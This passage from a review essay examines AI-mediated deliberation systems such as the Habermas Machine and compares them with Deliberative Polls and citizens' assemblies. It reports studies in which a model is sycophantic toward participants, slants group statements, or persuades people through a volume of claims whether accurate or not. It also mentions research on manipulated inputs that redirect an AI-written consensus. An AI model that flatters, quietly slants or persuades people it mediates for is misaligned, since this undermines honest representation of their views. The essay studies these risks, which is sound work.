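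The evidence that solitary writing made views more extreme is weak. The difference was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 3, was barely significant without correction, and had disappeared by the end. The experiment also fits Mercier and Sperber's view better than the word "reconcile" implies. The condition that worked was a conversation in which the chatbot could raise a competing consideration itself, which makes it somewhat different from deliberation within.

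Writing alone made people more likely to admit a gap in their knowledge. About 42 percent did so, compared with 22 percent of those who used the chatbot. People who admitted a gap rated their understanding of the policy lower, but admitting it did not lead to better arguments in the discussion. When the chatbot suggested that people look something up, 22 of 53 did, and those 22 shifted their opinions more than people did in the group discussions. Filling a gap might therefore matter more than admitting one, which would fit Goodin's finding about information-gathering, but so few people searched that this is only weak evidence.

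Two participants in the paper illustrate how reasoning can improve without a change of opinion. Both strongly opposed live facial recognition at the start and at the end, because of privacy and because people cannot opt out. The one who had written alone later gave the group brief stories of police abuse. The one who had used the chatbot granted that the technology could help find criminals and missing people, but argued that the risks to privacy and consent outweighed this. The first scored 3.8 and the second 7.4, a difference that comparing their first and last ratings would have missed. However, Li and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration, and the chatbot had itself mentioned identifying suspects, so the participant who used it does not deserve all the credit.

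Across the experiment as a whole, discussion quality differed between the conditions, but the total amount of opinion change did not. Researchers who measured only opinion change would have concluded that the chatbot had no effect.

### Which designs record anyone's reasoning

To find out whether people reasoned better, researchers need a record of their reasoning, which only some AI-mediated systems keep.

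Votes on statements don't show why people agree with them. Suppose Amira agrees that "the AI should respect people's privacy" after thinking about her medical records, and Ben agrees because the sentence sounds nice. Their votes are identical, so no later analysis can tell them apart. Tessler and colleagues similarly say in the 2026 essay that platforms such as Polis may miss the reasoning behind people's views. Holding the vote twice would show who had changed, but not why. The votes in Collective Constitutional AI therefore can't show whether anyone reflected. The votes on which values are wiser have the same limitation, although the interviews before them preserve some of people's reasons.

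OpenAI's participants explained their rankings of chatbot answers, which is an improvement on a vote alone. But because they explained them only once, their explanations show how they reasoned, not whether their reasoning improved.

The Habermas Machine comes close to collecting the writing needed to judge whether participants reason better. Every participant writes an opinion and later a critique, both in their own words. After the revised statement, they only rate, rank and answer survey questions, so there is no final text to compare with the first. Zaghouani proposes a system that would remove one person's contribution, generate the statement again and identify which clauses changed. This could show how that person influenced the group's statement, but not what they learned from it.

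Li and colleagues kept a fuller record than the other studies did, covering what people wrote while reflecting, what they said to one another, and their positions at three points. They could therefore follow the Medicaid participant who began with the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how this fitted with needing good health to work. The participant called the problem circular, and later said in the group discussion that the policy might unfairly hurt people too ill to work.

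DeepMind could partly test whether Habermas Machine participants reason better by asking them to write a second opinion, the same length as the first, after the final statement. Dev might simply repeat the group's sentence, so researchers could add a case the statement does not cover, such as a night when the single rooms are full and a dying patient is on a shared ward. If the single rooms changed his mind, his old objection should come back in that case.

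## How far the AI shapes the result

A model that writes a group's statement can affect the result in three ways. It can slant the text towards one side or leave a view out, it can give groups with different concerns much the same statement, and it can change what people believe. These effects don't always occur together, since a slanted statement may persuade nobody and a fair one may win people over by its style. Human editors have similar influence, as the choices behind the public constitution illustrate, but one model can write for every group at once.

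### Placing a text between "agree" and "disagree"

Tessler and colleagues checked the content of the Habermas Machine's statements with the sentence encoder mentioned earlier, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of 768 numbers. For each question, they also encoded one sentence that accepts the proposal and one that rejects it. The line between these two encodings is the position axis. To score how far a text leans towards agreement, they projected it onto this axis, which means finding the point on the line closest to the text's encoding.

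If d, a and x are the lists for the rejecting sentence, the accepting sentence and the text, the score can be written as

score = (x − d) · (a − d) / |a − d|²

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. On this scale, the rejecting sentence scores 0 and the accepting sentence scores 1.

Suppose each list has only two numbers and the proposal is that relatives may visit dying patients at any hour. The rejecting sentence, d, is at (1, 1), the accepting sentence, a, is at (5, 4), and the statement "Relatives should be free to visit at any hour, as long as other patients can rest", x, is at (4, 2). Then a − d is (4, 3) and x − d is (3, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 12 + 3 = 15. Dividing this by 25, the squared length of a − d, gives the statement a score of 0.6.

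A statement with a different condition, "Relatives should be free to visit at any hour if the patient wants them there", could be placed at (2.8, 3.6). Its difference from d is (1.8, 2.6), the products are 7.2 and 7.8, and the score is again 0.6. Only this second statement includes Ewa's concern about who decides, but both get the same score because the difference between them is at right angles to the axis. That difference is 2 units, which is sizeable given that "yes" and "no" are 5 units apart.

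Even as a measure of stance, the scores are rough, sharing only about 41 percent of their variation with people's own ratings.

### The weight of minority opinions

To test whether statements favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues treated each statement's score as a weighted average of the members' opinion scores, with weights that sum to one. They estimated the weights by regression across many groups, separately for each kind of split, such as four to one or three to two. They then added up the weights of the minority's opinions and averaged the totals.

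Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Suppose the majority's opinions in a group average 0.8 on the axis and the minority's average 0.2. A weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2 = 0.626, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.584. In this example, the critiques would move the statement about 0.04 towards the minority's average, which is 0.6 away from the majority's.

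With a standard error of 0.03, the 95 percent interval for the revised weight runs from about 0.30 to 0.42. The minority's weight may therefore be barely above its share or nearly 50 percent above it.

These results are evidence that the mediator doesn't simply side with the majority, since the minority's weight would then be close to zero. They don't show that the statements took up the minority's arguments, because a vaguer or more hesitant version of the majority's view might also score closer to the middle. The analysis also identifies minorities only by which side of neutral they are on, so Dev and Ewa would count as one minority. A statement could give that minority its full weight while including Dev's reason and leaving out Ewa's.

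### What the two bias tests leave open

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether slanted statements changed people's views. In the main cohorts, they checked whether groups that saw more statements on the majority's side of the median opinion moved further towards the majority. In the virtual citizens' assembly, they checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side had more members who moved towards agreement. Neither relationship was statistically significant.

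| Slant tested | Estimate | P value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the majority | 0.058 | 0.37 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Towards "agree" | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.25 |

Both intervals include zero, but they also include effects large enough to matter. If the second estimate is in plain proportions, its central value means that the share of members moving towards agreement would be 5 or 6 percentage points higher in a group whose statements all leaned that way than in a group whose statements leaned each way equally often. At the top of the interval, the difference would be 12 or 13 points. Errors in measuring how the statements leaned would usually make the estimate too small.

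The shifts that the test was meant to explain were of similar size:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Encourage more national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach carbon neutrality by 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The test is too imprecise to support the firm conclusion in the article's summary that biases in the AI did not cause these shifts.

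A more basic problem is that the test compares groups with one another, so it could miss a slant they all shared. Suppose the model leaned towards easier asylum by the same amount in all forty or so groups, and this raised support by 12 points in each. The estimate would be zero, because groups that moved slightly more would have seen the same slant as groups that moved slightly less. A slant on only some questions might show up as a difference between questions, but nine questions provide few comparisons.

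A more direct test would count how often statements about asylum fell on the "agree" side of their group's median opinion. If that happened much more than half the time across forty groups, the model would probably have a slant. The test would also need statements by human mediators as a baseline, because the encoder might place a model's polished prose differently from an opinion someone wrote in five minutes.

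*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) cites several studies that found a left-wing slant in what language models write about US politics. Such a slant could explain the shifts on prisons, asylum, wages and climate, but not the growth in support for national pride or the statistically insignificant rise in opposition to free childcare, from 33 to 41 percent.

But all five shifts were towards accepting the proposal as worded. A model that tends to accept a proposal and add conditions could cause this, and so could participants who become more agreeable after an hour of looking for common ground. It could also be chance, since five random shifts would all go towards agreement about once in 32 tries. Researchers could test the first two explanations by giving half the groups the opposite proposal, such as making it harder for asylum seekers to enter.

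### What summaries of public input leave out

Outside audits have mostly examined tasks larger than writing for five people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarizing up to 1,000 written opinions. The researchers had 4,500 people rate summaries and trained a small judge model on most of the ratings. The judge then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each person's opinion.

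The researchers asked participants whether their opinions on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives differed from those of most Americans. All 18 models represented the people who answered yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and up to 0.08 on tariffs, which corresponds to about two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale.

The researchers also used an encoder to identify minorities by the unusual content of their opinions, rather than by people's own impressions. Most models represented these minorities less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap between randomly assigned groups of the same sizes was only 0.001 to 0.002.

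The people who felt in the minority and the people whose answers were unusual overlapped by less than 10 percent. One person who felt in the minority had written that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as had many others. Another used AI to help brew kombucha, which was unusual, but did not feel in the minority. A system that protects only people who identify as a minority would therefore miss most of the unusual opinions.

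This finding is consistent with the Habermas Machine's proportional weights. In the earlier example, the initial statement at 0.63 is 0.17 away from the majority's average and 0.43 away from the minority's. Giving everyone equal weight produces a text closer to the larger side, so even a fair average would leave a gap. The gap is harder to justify in a long summary, which can describe a minority view separately instead of averaging it with the rest. Part of the gap might also come from the judge. Its scores correlated at only about 0.48 with people's ratings, and it may be worse at recognizing unusual opinions.

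Views can also disappear when a model writes on someone's behalf. In *DOCKET* (2026), models wrote public comments on proposed US regulations. Their comments agreed most with those from government and industry. Telling GPT models which group to write for changed their agreement with any one group by a few points at most, but it changed Llama models' agreement with labour by 10 to 18 points. The models also spread their claims almost evenly across provisions, while people concentrated on a few. *DOCKET* suggests that the formal language of rulemaking leads models to imitate the lawyers and officials who usually write in it.

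Low and colleagues found that opinions on Habermolt varied less when agents wrote them from what they remembered about their users than when the agents interviewed the users about the topic. Knowing more about a user in general did not seem to increase the variety. Across 772 opinions written from memory, those based on longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more similar to the other opinions in the same deliberation.

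Participants may also try to steer a system. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from a 2023 UK deliberation experiment to study how manipulated inputs can redirect an AI-written consensus and how to make systems more resistant to them.

### Groups that include AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* that variety can also shrink through repeated contact. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a shape-naming game. In each round, players in random pairs described the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and earned more money the more similar their sentences were. The researchers varied how many of the 24 players were AI agents and measured how similar the group's descriptions were at the end.

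| Share of AI agents | People and agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.725 |

With three agents, the group converged more strongly than people did alone, and people led the choice of descriptions. Eight or twelve agents disrupted agreement because neither the people nor the agents fully adapted to the other. With eighteen, the group converged again, but on the kind of description the agents used. Groups led by people compared the figure to familiar things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led group used geometric words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description relied on comparisons to familiar things, the average fell from 0.80 with three agents to 0.05 with eighteen.

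The agents had an advantage because their first descriptions, produced by the same model, were already much alike, and because they changed their wording less than people did in later rounds. People in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. Strong convergence therefore coincided with weaker endorsement, which measuring only the similarity of the descriptions would not have shown.

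The exact percentages deserve little weight. Each condition had only one session, so an increase of 8 percent might be no larger than the difference between two all-human groups. The 75 percent condition included only six people. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' model with a weaker one, a group with one-third agents scored 0.725 instead of 0.534, so the thresholds depend on the model. The game also paid people to match one another, and describing a shape as a set of triangles doesn't require anyone to give up a moral conviction.

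The share of agents doesn't translate directly to mediation either. The Habermas Machine has no AI participants, but it writes every statement that the group reads. The closest parallel is the agents' common starting point, because the same model, with the same habits of phrasing, writes for all forty groups in an assembly.

Using several models would help more if their tendencies differed. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) ran the same simulated discussion on six models in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. In each run, ten agents, all using the same model, started with a range of views on subsidies for electric vehicles and talked for 20 rounds. The standard deviation of their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, began at 0.47 and ended at 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.12 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.34 with GPT-4.1 and 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5.

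All six models narrowed the range of opinion, but the amount varied widely, even between two models from the same company. Discussion did not always cause the narrowing. When the researchers repeatedly surveyed agents that heard nothing from one another, the spread still fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5, but rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1. These figures don't show whether the models that converged settled on the same opinion, and simulated agents may not behave like people reading a model's text. Still, a result from one model is a poor guide to how much another would narrow opinion.

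### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Experiments in which researchers tell a chatbot to persuade people give some idea of how strongly it can influence their beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about UK policies. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, about as long as the Habermas Machine takes for one question. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved people's agreement 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

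The AI's advantage appears to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers limited it to writing at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people had almost no ability to tell when their partner was making things up.

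An interviewer or mediator also makes claims and suggests considerations, even if its designers never meant it to persuade. If the amount of information is what persuades people, the model's choice of facts and arguments could be enough to steer them. A mediator that presents both sides should have less effect than a chatbot arguing for one, because some of its claims will offset each other. But they will do so fully only if the selection is balanced.

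*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested this more directly with spoken conversations. Participants' opinions shifted in particular directions even when the model had no instruction to take a side. When it was told to take a side, it was most persuasive if that side matched the way it already leaned. The model was also sycophantic with nearly everyone, for example by validating what they said. This affected how people experienced the conversation but not how much their opinions changed, so participants' satisfaction with an interviewer is a poor guide to whether it influenced them.

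The moral graph's interviewer may have had more opportunity to influence people than the Habermas Machine. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that framed political issues in terms of values shifted attitudes among 336 participants. Those with moderate views seemed easiest to convince, while some with more extreme views became more entrenched. Unlike the moral graph's interviewer, these chatbots had instructions to persuade, but the interviewer did propose values in its own words and ask people to accept them.

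Trust in a mediator's neutrality could add to its influence. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reviews research which found that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they consider it less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. That could be useful in deliberation, and preliminary evidence suggests that hearing the other side from a chatbot reduces hostility towards that side. But the same openness would make it harder for people to notice if the chatbot's account was slanted.

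When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. One mediated session is therefore unlikely to change someone's values permanently, though small slants could matter more over many rounds.

### Measuring and limiting the influence

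Warnings can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a brief explanation that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a short message saying the model was biased against the reader's party cut persuasion by 28 percent. But this message challenged the model's credibility without helping readers judge its arguments. In a deliberation, such a warning might lead Dev to dismiss the true report about single rooms as well as any slant.

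Publishing a system's prompts lets outsiders see what its designers asked for. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that the designers of the Habermas Machine could prompt it to highlight areas of disagreement instead of writing a consensus statement. But according to Zaghouani's summary of Palomo Hernández's argument, the optimization target, training data and aggregation method also reflect a view of what deliberation should achieve, so outsiders would need to see those too.

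Running several models on the same opinions can show which parts of the output depend on the model. *When Models Disagree* (2026) ran this test on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what shops must stock to take part in a food assistance programme. Models that identified a comment's stance about equally well still produced materially different themes. An audit that measured only stance, as the Habermas Machine's position axis does, would have missed this difference.

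An assembly could also assign ten groups to each of four models. If support for easier asylum rose under all four, one model's tendencies could not fully explain the rise. All four could still share a slant, so researchers also need statements written by people. Human mediators have biases too, but these vary from person to person and should partly cancel out across many groups, while a single model's bias would be repeated in every group.

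The best existing evidence that the effect isn't purely due to the AI is that views converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement won. But those groups discussed different questions, so their results don't show whether human-written statements would also have moved forty groups in the same direction on asylum. Repeating the assembly's nine questions with human mediators in half the groups would test that.

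## Deliberative Polls and citizens' assemblies as a standard

Support for letting in asylum seekers more easily rose by 12 points in DeepMind's virtual assembly. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what similar people would conclude after a more thorough discussion. In Deliberative Polls and citizens' assemblies, randomly selected people study an issue, discuss it and question experts. These two formats, which political scientists have studied for decades, are the closest thing to an established standard for informed public judgement.

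### How the two formats work

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time and good information. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. Organizers survey a random sample of the population before giving it any information.
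2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks these for balance and accuracy.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups. A moderator tries to bring up the arguments on both sides without revealing a view.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
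5. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.

Groups in a Deliberative Poll never vote or write a joint text, so nobody has to side openly with the majority. A poll usually lasts a long weekend, and the organizers pay for several hundred people's travel and hotel rooms. Online discussion avoids that expense, and Fishkin and colleagues value it because it would let many more people take part.

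Like participants in a Deliberative Poll, members of a citizens' assembly are selected at random, learn about the issue and talk in small groups. They must also reach joint recommendations, which takes longer. The assembly in British Columbia had about 160 members, who met on successive weekends. An assembly therefore costs more per member than a one-weekend poll, but it can have fewer members because it is meant to give advice rather than measure changes of opinion statistically.

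Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, is the best-known case of such advice leading to a national decision. Its 99 members spent five weekends on the constitutional ban on abortion and, as Tessler and colleagues note, heard testimony from a range of experts. In a secret ballot in April 2017, 64 percent of members recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban.

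The similar percentages suggest that the members' views were fairly close to the public's, although the two votes were on different questions and a long public campaign took place between them. The outcome is good evidence that an assembly can influence the law, but weaker evidence about how well the members reasoned, because politicians can also follow advice that happens to suit them.

### America in One Room

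Deliberative Polls make it easier to get evidence about reasoning, because they measure each person's views twice and often have a control group. In September 2019, 526 registered American voters met in Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but had no briefings or discussions.

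Each of the five subjects had group discussions and a session with experts. Every session lasted 90 minutes, for a total of at least 15 hours. That is about 19 minutes per proposal, not much more than the 15 minutes Habermas Machine participants spend on a question. But the Dallas groups had at least three hours for each subject, and what they learned about one immigration proposal could help them consider the next.

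Fishkin and colleagues were most interested in 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15 percent of one party began at one end of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), at least 15 percent of the other party began at the opposite end, and most of each party was on the same side as its most extreme members. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 19, they were significantly closer or had ended up on the same side. The average gap across all 26 shrank from about 3.9 points to 3.0.

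| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |

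On all four of these proposals, both parties moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle, and the gap shrank because one party moved further. Support for the bonds fell from 62 to 21 percent among Democrats and from 15 to 5 percent among Republicans. A mediator looking for a compromise would probably not have produced that result. It looks more like people discovering a drawback, and Democrats did raise concerns about what some of the economic proposals would cost, given the national debt.

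People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Someone at 10 can only stay put or come down, but the limits of the scale don't fully explain these changes, because Fishkin and colleagues found that they differed significantly from the control group's on all 26. Feelings towards the other party also improved, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans on the usual "thermometer" scale, while the control group's stayed the same.

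The control group helps rule out news events and the effect of answering a survey twice as explanations. It can't show which part of the weekend mattered, because its members had no briefings, discussion or experts and didn't spend three days in a hotel with strangers. Other Deliberative Polls have separated some of these parts. Fishkin and colleagues report that people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This resembles DeepMind's finding that people who read one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge.

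*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that opinion change after deliberation is related to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and that the usual measures of polarization may miss the resulting changes. The relationship varied with how the researchers defined a good argument. It is also only an association, so people may have taken up arguments more readily because their views were already changing.

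### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one score, from 0 for most liberal to 10 for most conservative. On immigration, participants' average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back at 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, participants became more conservative over the weekend, moving from 4.26 to 4.79, but were back at 4.34 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out", and warmer feelings towards the other party faded similarly.

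Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 points among participants and by 4 among the control group. Participants had been slightly more liberal and more likely to have a degree from the start, so the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their original opinions, party, education and other characteristics. The model also worked well for most participants, but those with middling policy views were more likely to favour Biden than it predicted.

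Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening. Ten months later, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did, were more confident that their political opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about who controlled Congress. Their engagement with politics seems to have lasted, but most of their new conclusions about refugees and taxes did not.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversion hardly matters for a public consultation, because the point is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a government that wants advice next month. But anyone who wants to train an AI on people's reflected values would have to decide whether to use the answers from the Sunday in Dallas or those from the following July. If people had simply forgotten the arguments, the Sunday answers are the better guide to their reflected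 values. The July answers may be closer to what they think if the friendly atmosphere in Dallas had swayed them. Researchers could find out more by reminding half the participants of the main arguments after ten months. If the old shifts came back in that group, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

### What can go wrong in a small group

Even a well-run discussion can change people's views for reasons unrelated to the arguments. One danger is group polarization, where a group that leans one way moves further in that direction. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* uses the example of a jury setting punitive damages against a company whose misconduct seriously injured a child. If the jurors each favour a large award beforehand, group polarization would lead them to agree on an even larger one. Fishkin and colleagues trace the effect to two causes that the legal scholar Cass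 Sunstein identified. Members mostly hear arguments for the side the group already favours, and they adjust their positions by comparing themselves with the others.

Group members may also converge because they dislike disagreeing, or they may defer to men and to richer or better-educated members, which critics call domination. Researchers can measure convergence, polarization and domination by placing opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Convergence is the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions. Polarization is how far the group's average opinion moves towards the nearer end of the scale, and domination is how far it moves towards the advantaged members' original average.

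Suppose the five people in the hospital group rate night visits at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 before their discussion. Dev and Ewa, the two opponents, then move to 0.6 and 0.5. The standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.14 and the average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the group has converged and polarized. These numbers would be the same whether Dev and Ewa had given in to the majority or had learned that dying patients have single rooms. One group's figures therefore can't reveal a distortion, but the same pattern across many groups would be a reason to suspect social pressure.

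Across 21 Deliberative Polls, with 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, discussion showed no strong or routine tendency towards homogenization, polarization or domination. This fits the design, because random assignment and balanced materials give groups arguments on both sides, and the private survey reduces the pressure to conform. The result doesn't show that other discussions avoid these problems, since most lack a Deliberative Poll's trained moderators.

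Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed 9,810 speeches from an online Deliberative Poll of young Americans in 2021. The 664 participants talked in 116 groups with an automated moderator. Socially advantaged participants spoke more in the way that traditional standards of deliberation reward, but their opinions did not necessarily sway the others. These findings may not apply widely, because most participants came through colleges and about three-quarters were studying for a bachelor's degree or already had one. Kim also cites research in which jurors of colour changed their minds more often than white jurors did.

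Another study Kim cites gives reason for caution about the Discourse Quality Index, which Li and colleagues used to score discussions after a chat with an AI. In a Deliberative Poll on European Union policy, working-class participants scored lower on the index. They justified their views but were less likely to mention the global economy, which counted as an appeal to the common good. A chatbot that taught people to make such references could raise their scores without improving their reasoning.

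### Who chooses the briefings

People who have thought little about an issue may learn most of what they know about it from the organizers. Whoever writes the briefing decides which facts to include and which objections to answer. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use Deliberative Polls as a standard for judging AI, but they accept that experts cannot make these choices from a "view from nowhere".

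America in One Room had several safeguards against bias. A nonpartisan committee and subject experts with opposing perspectives checked the materials, groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers, and more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. Participants moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy, so the materials probably did not push everything one way. But each briefing could have had its own slant. A committee of Democrats and Republicans may also overlook an argument that neither party makes, just as both halves of the hospital group argued about families and noise while only Ewa thought of asking the patient.

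A second committee could write its own briefings, and the organizers could give each set to half the groups. Similar shifts in both halves would mean that it mattered little who wrote the briefings. An independent team should also analyse the results, since Fishkin invented the method and is the lead author of both studies of America in One Room.

### The three AI systems beside the standard

Leaving briefings out of an AI experiment doesn't avoid the problem with them, because participants then rely on what they already know and on what the model or the other participants tell them, and no committee has checked that information. The table compares the Habermas Machine's assembly and the main experiments with the other two systems to the features of the older formats.

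| Feature | Habermas Machine's virtual assembly | Moral graph elicitation | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 200 UK residents, chosen by lottery to match the population | 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics | 1,002 Americans who matched the population but already followed AI |
| Balanced briefing | None | None | None |
| Discussion among participants | None; a model writes a statement from their opinions | None; each person talks to a model and reads stories it wrote | None; people vote on one another's statements |
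| Questions to experts | None | None | None |
| Same questions before and after | Yes | No | No |
| Joint result | One statement per group and question | A graph of values | A list of principles |

All three studies come reasonably close to the standard in how they selected participants, but fall further short on everything meant to improve people's judgement. The virtual assembly had no learning phase, though organizers could have sent members a short briefing between its weekly sessions. Only the virtual assembly asked people the same questions before and after, so only its shifts in opinion can be compared directly with those in a Deliberative Poll. The other two studies may still produce a useful record of what people value, but they don't measure how much anyone's views changed.

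### Fishkin's trilemma

Most of the missing features take time and money, so they are hard to offer to many people. Fishkin describes this as a trilemma. A democratic process should include as many people as possible, weigh everyone's voice equally and let people think carefully about the issue, but doing all three at once is very hard. A general election includes everyone and counts votes equally, but most voters have little reason to study the issues. In an open online forum, anyone can join and argue at length, but the people with the most time or the best organization dominate. Deliberative Polls combine equality with careful thought, but only for a few hundred people.

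Tessler and colleagues argue in their 2026 essay that AI mediation could ease the trilemma. They begin with the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which must weigh waiting time against the years of life a transplant would add. Patients, doctors and other experts worked out new rules that both medical practitioners and patient groups praised, but it took them 20 years. A mediator that can read everyone's opinion in seconds might let many more people take part in such decisions and reach them much sooner.

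No human mediator could combine a thousand opinions into one text, but a language model could, either by reading them all at once or by working in stages. In the essay's example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine writes a statement for each table, merges these statements in groups of ten, and then merges the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. To promote equality, designers can choose the rule that counts people's predicted rankings, and could even give minorities extra weight. To improve deliberation, they could have the AI assistant mentioned earlier prepare people before the group stage.

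The case is strongest for participation, but even there it is mostly a forecast, because DeepMind's groups had no more than five members. Merging in stages also carries a risk that doesn't arise in a group of five. Suppose one person at each of the 100 tables agrees with Ewa that the patient should decide. Each table's statement could reasonably leave out a view held by only one member in ten, and the view would then be gone by the second stage, even though 100 people held it. A model given all 1,000 opinions together could at least detect it.

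The Habermas Machine saves time by leaving out much of the deliberation that makes a Deliberative Poll valuable. A system that let a million people write a paragraph and rate some drafts would solve the problem of scale, but it would not give them the deliberation that participants had in Dallas. The assistant that Tessler and colleagues propose might restore some of it, but the system they tested did not include one.

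AI could also take over a smaller part of the process. Stanford's online platform automates only the moderator's job of making sure everyone gets a turn, and leaves the conversation to people. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated these discussions as highly as ones with human moderators. Ratings have the weaknesses already described, but automating the moderator removes one of the main costs while people still have to answer one another.

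### DeliberationBench

If Deliberative Polls are the standard, researchers can test whether talking to an AI changes opinions the way the polls do. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room. Some proposals concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and the rest came from Meta's forum on how chatbots should behave.

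The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The models were told only not to reveal their name or maker, with no instruction to persuade anyone or stay neutral. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and all participants rated the proposals before and after their conversation.

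About 44 percent of those who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it held within each political party. The control group showed no such association, so the shifts depended on discussing the issue, not just on thinking about it alone or using a chatbot.

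The conversations did not bring people closer together, however.

| Change in opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 | Original polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation), political questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Spread (standard deviation), chatbot questions | −0.13 | +0.10 |
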